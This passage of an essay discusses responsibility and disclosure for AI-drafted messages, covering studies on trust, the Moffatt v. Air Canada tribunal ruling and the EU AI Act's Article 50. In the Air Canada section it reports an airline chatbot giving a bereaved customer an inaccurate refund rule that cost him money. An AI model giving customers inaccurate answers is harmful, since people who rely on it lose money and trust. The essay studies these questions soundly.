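These impressions affected both trust and persuasion. In a game played for real money, 802 readers entrusted about 1.6p more, out of 20p, to writers whose paragraphs came from AI. The AI paragraphs also shifted the opinions of 7,996 other readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones did. Both effects were larger where the AI had changed readers' impressions more.

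"Distortion" may be too strong for some of these changes. Röttger and colleagues measured how far the AI paragraph changed the impression left by the writer's own paragraph, which may itself have been misleading. Someone who writes awkwardly can seem less sure of her views than she is, and a better paragraph would correct that impression. The participants also had little at stake, and would probably have checked a letter to an employer more carefully. But the study makes it hard to treat a click on "send" as proof that a message represents its sender well.

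A sender who approves an AI-written draft is answerable for what it says. If a reader asks for her reasons, "the AI wrote it" is not an adequate answer, because she chose to send it. Whether the message is also attributable to her, as an expression of her own commitments, depends on whether she would defend its opinions as firmly as the text states them. If she would back down at the first question, she has approved the wording but does not hold the view. Before sending a draft, she could ask herself what she would say if the recipient phoned to discuss it.

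The research leader's style matters less than whether she has thought through each claim in a message. If she has, the message could still be fully hers even with no trace of her style. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) used software to identify which of 50 people had written each blog post. The software was right about 81.5% of the original posts, but only 15% after an AI model had rewritten them to be clearer and more professional. Telling the model to preserve the writer's voice did not prevent most of this drop, although correcting only grammar and spelling caused a much smaller one. A friend might recognize the writer more often than the software did, but even a perfect imitation of the research leader's style would not show that she had seen the message.

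### Credit and blame

People do not always hold senders to this standard. Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung studied pairs of people who talked while completing a task, some with an app that suggested replies. Hancock and colleagues report that when the conversation failed, participants held their partner significantly less responsible if the app had been used. Hohenstein and Jung described the AI as a moral crumple zone. This reverses Elish's idea, since participants shifted some of the blame from a human to the machine.

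This leniency is deserved only if the suggestions limited what the partner could say. Most such apps let people ignore the suggestions and type something else. Readers have been stricter about older tools. Hancock and colleagues cite research in which readers blamed the writer, not the spellchecker, for spelling mistakes.

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued in 2023 that people who use generative AI to produce a good text with little effort or skill deserve little credit for it, but can still deserve blame for a harmful one. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues later ran an experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave people more credit for a beneficial text if the AI model had learned from those people's own earlier writing, but this mostly made no significant difference to blame for a harmful text. The result fits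 the idea that credit and blame depend on different things.

Ordinary ideas about care can explain the asymmetry, although it sounds unfair. Suppose the research leader's agent sends two letters of condolence that she hasn't read. One is very well judged, and the other names the wrong person as dead. She deserves blame for the second letter but no praise for the first, because she put no effort into it. She was equally careless both times and was lucky with the first. If she had spent an hour working on the first letter, she would have earned some credit for it.

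### What Air Canada's chatbot told a customer

A company's chatbot may answer customers all day without anyone at the company reading the replies. It is a borderline case under Hancock and colleagues' definition because it represents a company rather than an individual, but it raises the same question of whose statement the customer has received. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ruled on one such reply in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

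In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the reply also linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada would not pay. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

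Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though the airline had not used those words. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

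The airline also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Finally, Air Canada relied on its contract with passengers, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant terms.

Rivers found that the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation. It owed Moffatt a duty of care, it failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages. The damages seem to be $10 too low. The two fares listed in the decision add up to $1,640.36, which is consistent with Moffatt's calculation, but Rivers used a total of $1,630.36 and changed Moffatt's figure, which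 seems to have been right.

The decision's legal importance is limited. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, calls it a milestone but also an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), writing to a mailing list on the law of obligations, described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case does not settle how courts should treat a language model that composes its own sentences.

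The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay, but did not decide who at the airline had done wrong. It did not investigate who had written or approved the chatbot's answers, or whether anyone had compared them with the website. Someone who knew the refund rule and let the chatbot give the wrong answer may be to blame, while the representative who replied to Moffatt in February probably had no part in that answer.

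The airline's later conduct is easier to criticise than the original error. After its representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, the airline could have paid Moffatt. Instead it offered a $200 coupon and then disowned the chatbot's answer, much as the ticket company in Nickel's example disowned its agreements. People at Air Canada made these choices without a chatbot. The tribunal could order the airline to pay, but had no way to make those people feel remorse.

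A company could also be morally responsible for a chatbot's false statement without being legally liable for it. Suppose another airline tests its chatbot thoroughly, corrects every error it finds, and still gives one customer in a million a false answer. A negligence claim might fail because the airline took reasonable care. But the customer would have lost money by trusting the airline's answer, and on Nickel's account the false statement would still be the airline's own. The airline would owe the customer a correction and an apology from a person, and would find it hard to justify keeping the money.

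## Should senders disclose that AI was used?

A customer who types a question into a chat window on an airline's website can usually guess that software will answer, but a student who gets an emailed apology from her supervisor has no reason to suspect that software wrote it. The student whose apology came from the research leader's agent now falsely believes that her supervisor thought about her.

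### For and against a duty to disclose

The most obvious reason to disclose is to avoid deceiving the recipient. The research leader never claimed to have written the apology herself, but an email in her name gives that impression, and she chose to let an agent send such emails. People also treat a message as evidence about its sender, so someone who gets a long, careful letter of thanks will overestimate the sender's effort if the letter took ten seconds to produce. Recipients also need to know whom to question when a message contains a mistake. Students who arrive late because of a wrong seminar notice would benefit from knowing that an agent sends the notices, since other notices may be wrong too.

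But senders should not have to disclose every use of AI. Phones correct spelling and suggest the next word, so nearly every message would carry a label, and people would soon stop reading the labels. "AI-assisted" could mean that software moved a comma or that it wrote the whole letter. Such a duty could also be unfair. An engineer who writes in her third language and checks every sentence of an AI draft may work harder on an email than a native speaker who writes one quickly without AI, but only she would have to add a label that makes her look lazy.

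A narrower duty avoids most of these objections. A sender should disclose AI use if the recipient would otherwise have a false belief about how the message was produced, and if that belief affects how the recipient responds. This duty covers the apology, but not the engineer's email or a correct seminar notice. It also covers some references, because an employer takes a reference as the referee's own judgement of the candidate. The employer would be misled if an AI system made up the praise from the student's CV, but would not be mistaken about anything important if the research leader gave the system her notes on the student and checked the draft against them.

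This test depends on what recipients expect, which will change as more people write with AI.

### What disclosure does to trust

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested whether people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in every one. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, a summary from their university, gives three of the results:

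- students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor used AI for grading;
- investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use;
- clients placed 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed it.

According to Glessmer (2025), who discusses the paper on her blog, the grading experiment also included a professor who disclosed help from a teaching assistant and one who disclosed nothing. More surprisingly, she reports that people trusted an AI system acting alone more than a person who disclosed using AI.

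Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through a detector.

Participants who read nothing about AI presumably assumed that the person had done the work unaided, so the drop largely reflects what people think of using AI and does not show that they dislike honesty. Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), traces the drop to three impressions: that the person is departing from normal practice, is less committed to the work, and is less authentic. Their example is a manager who tells her team that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. The team may reasonably worry that she has avoided judging the candidates herself.

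The penalty also depends on the kind of message. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan each read four of 18 texts. AI had written all the texts, which ranged from an encyclopedia entry about an animal to a letter encouraging a friend in hospital. Participants rated the fictitious author on qualities such as trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited some share of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings.

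Across 990 pairs of ratings, disclosing AI use generally lowered people's opinion of the author on all four qualities, most steeply for social and personal writing. Participants said that the text now seemed less sincere, that the author had made less effort, or that AI didn't suit the occasion. Those who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

Asking people the same questions again right after telling them something new encourages them to change their answers. These readers also formed an impression of the author before they heard about the AI, so their experience was more like finding out afterwards than seeing a label at the top of a letter.

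### Weaker evidence of character

A reader may think less of someone for sending an AI-assisted apology because she takes the use of AI as a sign that he is cold, or just because she thinks the apology reveals less about him. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which, using two studies with 399 participants in total.

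In one study, participants imagined getting a message from John, a friend, after people had harshly criticised an event the two of them had planned. John either apologised or blamed the participant. Half the messages carried the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person (*w*) and a cold person (*c*) would be to write this way. The researchers combined the ratings into a score:

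*w* / (*w* + *c*)

A score of 0.5 means the message gives no evidence about whether John is warm or cold. In a made-up example, an apology rated 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one scores 0.8. If the label changes the ratings to 6 and 4, the score falls to 0.6, so the apology is still evidence that John is warm, but weaker.

The results followed this pattern, with the label making the apology weaker evidence of warmth and the blame weaker evidence of coldness. In the other study, which added messages of thanks and boasting, the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies, but not for boasting and blame.

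On this account, much of the penalty is a sensible correction. Someone who learns that AI helped to write an apology has less reason to take its wording as a sign that the sender was sorry. Unfortunately, by the same reasoning, a manager who sends a cruel email may seem less cruel if she adds that AI helped to write it, even though she is just as responsible for sending it.

Labelling a message as AI-written may do little to protect people from being persuaded by it. Khadpe and colleagues cite research by Aydin and Malle (2024) and by Gallegos and colleagues (2025) in which people found arguments just as persuasive when they believed AI had written them, even though they trusted an AI source less. A voter might think less of a party for sending her an AI-written leaflet and still come to share its view on taxes.

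### Does the cost excuse silence?

A sender who cares only about her reputation has a reason not to disclose that she used AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing it would lower trust in her by 16 points and being exposed by someone else would lower it by 24. She would then lose less trust on average by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure were more than two in three.

The real chance of exposure is probably much lower. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long et al., 2025) studied public health messages and found that readers did not suspect AI in professional-quality messages that didn't mention it. When readers learned about the AI afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. The warning that exposure is worse than disclosure is therefore true, but it may not deter many people from hiding their use of AI.

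Schilke and Reimann found that senders are penalised for disclosing AI use whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory, so making it compulsory does not remove the penalty. A rule that everyone should disclose can penalise only those who obey it, even when their work is just as good.

People can also obey such a rule without revealing much. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, describes how scholars might underreport their use of AI without quite lying. They may forget early conversations with a chatbot because they later rewrote everything, compare themselves with someone who accepts whatever the chatbot produces, or write that they "consulted" AI tools, which could mean almost anything. Loi argues that the temptation is strongest for the most important work, where the author has the most to lose. This claim is plausible, though it is based on reasoning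 about incentives rather than measurement.

Hiding AI use also harms people who don't use AI. If readers know that many senders hide it, they have reason to doubt every well-written apology, including those that someone spent an hour writing without AI.

Fear of losing trust is usually a poor excuse for not disclosing AI use. If the research leader hides her use of an AI agent because students would trust her less, she is relying on trust she expects to lose if they find out. Their reaction would show that the information matters to them.

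But people can also react unfairly to things that are none of their business. A job applicant with dyslexia might use software to correct his spelling. Unless the job requires him to spell unaided, telling the employer would reveal nothing relevant and might lead it to conclude wrongly that he was lazy. He can reasonably say nothing, though he should not lie if the employer asks. The benefits office, however, should not keep claimants ignorant of how it decides their claims just to protect its own reputation.

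Employers and journals that require disclosure and then penalize people for it share responsibility for the concealment that follows. Ober reports that Schilke and Reimann recommend making AI use seem normal and legitimate at work, and that the penalty may fade as people get used to the technology. It would be good if the unfair part of the penalty faded, but the student would still have reason to think less of an apology that her supervisor never read, even if such apologies became common.

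### Three disclosures for one letter

How a recipient can use a disclosure depends on what it includes. Suppose the benefits office adds one of three disclosures to its refusal letter to the claimant whose job ended in March.

| Disclosure | What the claimant learns | What it does for answerability |
|---|---|---|
| "AI was used" | Software played some part, large or small | Very little, because she still has nobody to question |
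| "AI drafted this letter and Daniel checked it" | A particular person says he reviewed it | She can ask Daniel what he checked and why he approved it |
| A full record of the process | Which records the system used, what it drafted, what Daniel opened and what he changed | She or an adviser can test Daniel's answer against the record |

The bare label does not show whether anyone examined her claim, which is what she most needs to know. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, found that people in schools care about this too. They interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. Teachers mostly gave work to AI when they could check the result against an outside standard, such as a textbook or a marking scheme. Nine accepted AI drafts or more substantial help with lesson plans, but none accepted AI-drafted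 learning objectives, because they judged the rest of the lesson by its objectives. Eleven did not use AI to encourage or support students.

One teacher who checked an AI-generated test found that only three or four of its 12 questions matched the textbook. But even when AI's marking could be checked against an answer key, several teachers at government schools would not let it mark quizzes, because they thought students expected to see the teacher's own effort.

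The teachers disagreed about disclosure. One said they would always tell students about AI feedback, while another expected students who were told to dismiss the feedback as entirely AI-generated. The student accepted AI wording if it conveyed the teacher's own reading of the work, but rejected feedback that a teacher had pasted in without reading. Farooq and colleagues conclude that people take disclosure as information about whether the teacher reviewed the work. They suggest that teachers state what they checked and changed, because a label saying only that AI was used doesn't show this review.

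This suggestion relies on the views of very few people. It can be reconciled with Schilke and Reimann's finding that trust fell even when people said a human had reviewed the output, because students could trust a teacher who describes her review less than one who says nothing, but more than one who says only that she used AI. "I marked this against the rubric and changed two of the AI's comments" is also more informative than "a human reviewed this". The Punjab study did not test whether students would trust such a statement.

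More detailed disclosure may reduce trust further. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that news readers' trust fell after a detailed disclosure of AI use but not after a one-line disclosure. Both made readers more likely to check the sources, and the detailed one had the larger effect. About two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version. For the claimant, less trust and more checking would be good, because the wage record was wrong.

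The disclosure that names Daniel has a danger of its own. With two minutes for each file, he may not really have checked it, and his name on the letter could make him a moral crumple zone. The office should say exactly what he did:

> Software drafted this letter from our earnings record, which shows wages in April. Daniel compared those wages with the income limit. He did not check whether the record was up to date. If the record is wrong, you can call him on this number.

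This statement gives an explanation as well as a disclosure. An office that would be embarrassed to print it has a good reason to change how it reviews claims.

### A record of the whole process

Loi defends the most demanding kind of disclosure, in the unusual case of AI-assisted work in moral philosophy. Readers of philosophy have always inferred from a text how its author thinks. AI can now produce citations, objections and signs of hard thought when nobody has thought hard about anything. Loi therefore wants authors to publish a record that lets readers answer three questions:

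- Where did a person exercise judgement, for instance by rejecting what the AI suggested?
- How did the ideas develop?
- Is there reason to believe that the author understands and endorses the result?

The record would start with a guide to the files and a short declaration of how the author used AI. The author would argue that the record is adequate, and readers could check that claim against logs of the drafts and revisions. Loi used AI models to draft much of the paper, archived its record as a demonstration, and left others to judge whether that record is adequate.

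One objection is that a sound argument is sound whoever or whatever wrote it. Loi replies that philosophers have never agreed that soundness is all that matters. Some think philosophy is partly a way of examining one's own life, which no one can do by approving someone else's text. Loi accepts that readers may not need a record for a simple argument with clear premises.

Faked records are harder to prevent. An AI system could invent a history in which the author constantly overruled it. Loi thinks different readers look for different things, so no single fake could satisfy all of them. This seems optimistic, since someone willing to fake a record could ask the system to include something for each kind of reader. Logs that software saves as events happen are harder to invent than an account written afterwards, though whoever controls the logs may still be able to alter them.

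It would be ridiculous to attach a full record to a two-line email, and most claimants would not want one with every letter. But the office could keep the record and supply it on request. If Daniel says he looked for evidence about when the job ended, but the log shows he never opened the employer's letter, the claimant's adviser can ask him about it. She still needs to be able to reach him by phone, because the record is no substitute for his own explanation.

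### Article 50 of the AI Act

European law now requires some disclosures. The text in the European Commission's *Article 50* sets out these main duties:

- Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. This does not apply when AI only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user put in.
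- Deployers must tell people when they use AI to recognise their emotions or sort them into categories by their biometric data.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Some law enforcement uses are exempt, and artistic deepfakes need only a less intrusive disclosure. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers whose systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

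The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation. The guidelines suggest the following answers for the research leader and the benefits office.

| Message | Does Article 50 require people to be told about the AI? |
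|---|---|
| The research leader's agent corresponds with a student by itself | Yes |
| The research leader properly reviews an AI draft and sends it herself | No |
| The benefits office publishes an AI-written article about new benefit rules that nobody has reviewed | Yes |
| An official checks the article's substance, and the office takes editorial responsibility for it | No |
| A caseworker sends a claimant an AI-drafted refusal | Probably not, because the letter is private and the claimant is not conversing with the system |

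For agents, the Commission goes further than the wording of Article 50, saying that providers must design them to disclose whom they are acting for as well as that they are AI. This does more for answerability than a label saying only that the agent is AI, because the student learns whose agent has promised that she will get comments by Friday.

Article 50 gives the claimant less, even though a refusal can leave her unable to pay the rent. Article 26(11) of the Act will help her more. It requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty is due to apply to systems such as the benefits model from December 2027.

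### Can review replace disclosure?

The exemption for text on matters of public interest applies only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission says review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance and at least checks the facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough, and neither is "cursory editorial approval", so Colin's click without reading the text would not qualify. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

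Accepting human review in place of a label is sensible for a storm warning. Under the Commission's guidelines, a weather institute must label an AI-generated warning on social media if nobody has reviewed it, but an AI-generated safety warning is exempt if a public official has approved it under the agency's responsibility. People in the path of a storm need the warning to be right and someone to answer for it if it is wrong. Once a competent official has checked it, a label would add little and might lead some people to distrust a warning they ought to follow. The exemption also gives publishers who would rather avoid a label a reason to review what they publish.

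Unfortunately, it also rewards publishers for pretending to review articles. A reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the article, whether AI wrote it and an editor checked it, or whether the publisher broke the law. Even a sincere review can miss mistakes, as the experiments on reviewers showed. Publishers could reduce these problems by keeping a record of what they checked and by explaining on their websites how they use AI. The explanation would also help the many readers who want to know about AI use, even if they have no strong claim to a label on every article.

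Review is a worse substitute for disclosure in the benefits office. If Daniel misses the mistake, only the claimant might still catch it, and she is more likely to look if she knows that software drafted the letter from an earnings record. So the office owes her disclosure as well as a proper review.

Personal messages are different again, because their value depends partly on the sender's attention. Suppose the research leader asks AI to draft a letter of condolence. If she thinks about the colleague who died and changes the draft until it says what she means, the letter won't mislead his family about anything that matters, and she doesn't need to mention the AI. If she only checks that the name is right, they will believe she gave him more thought than she did. The law does not require her to label a private letter as AI-drafted. A label would be honest but would hurt the family, and writing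 two sentences herself would be kinder.
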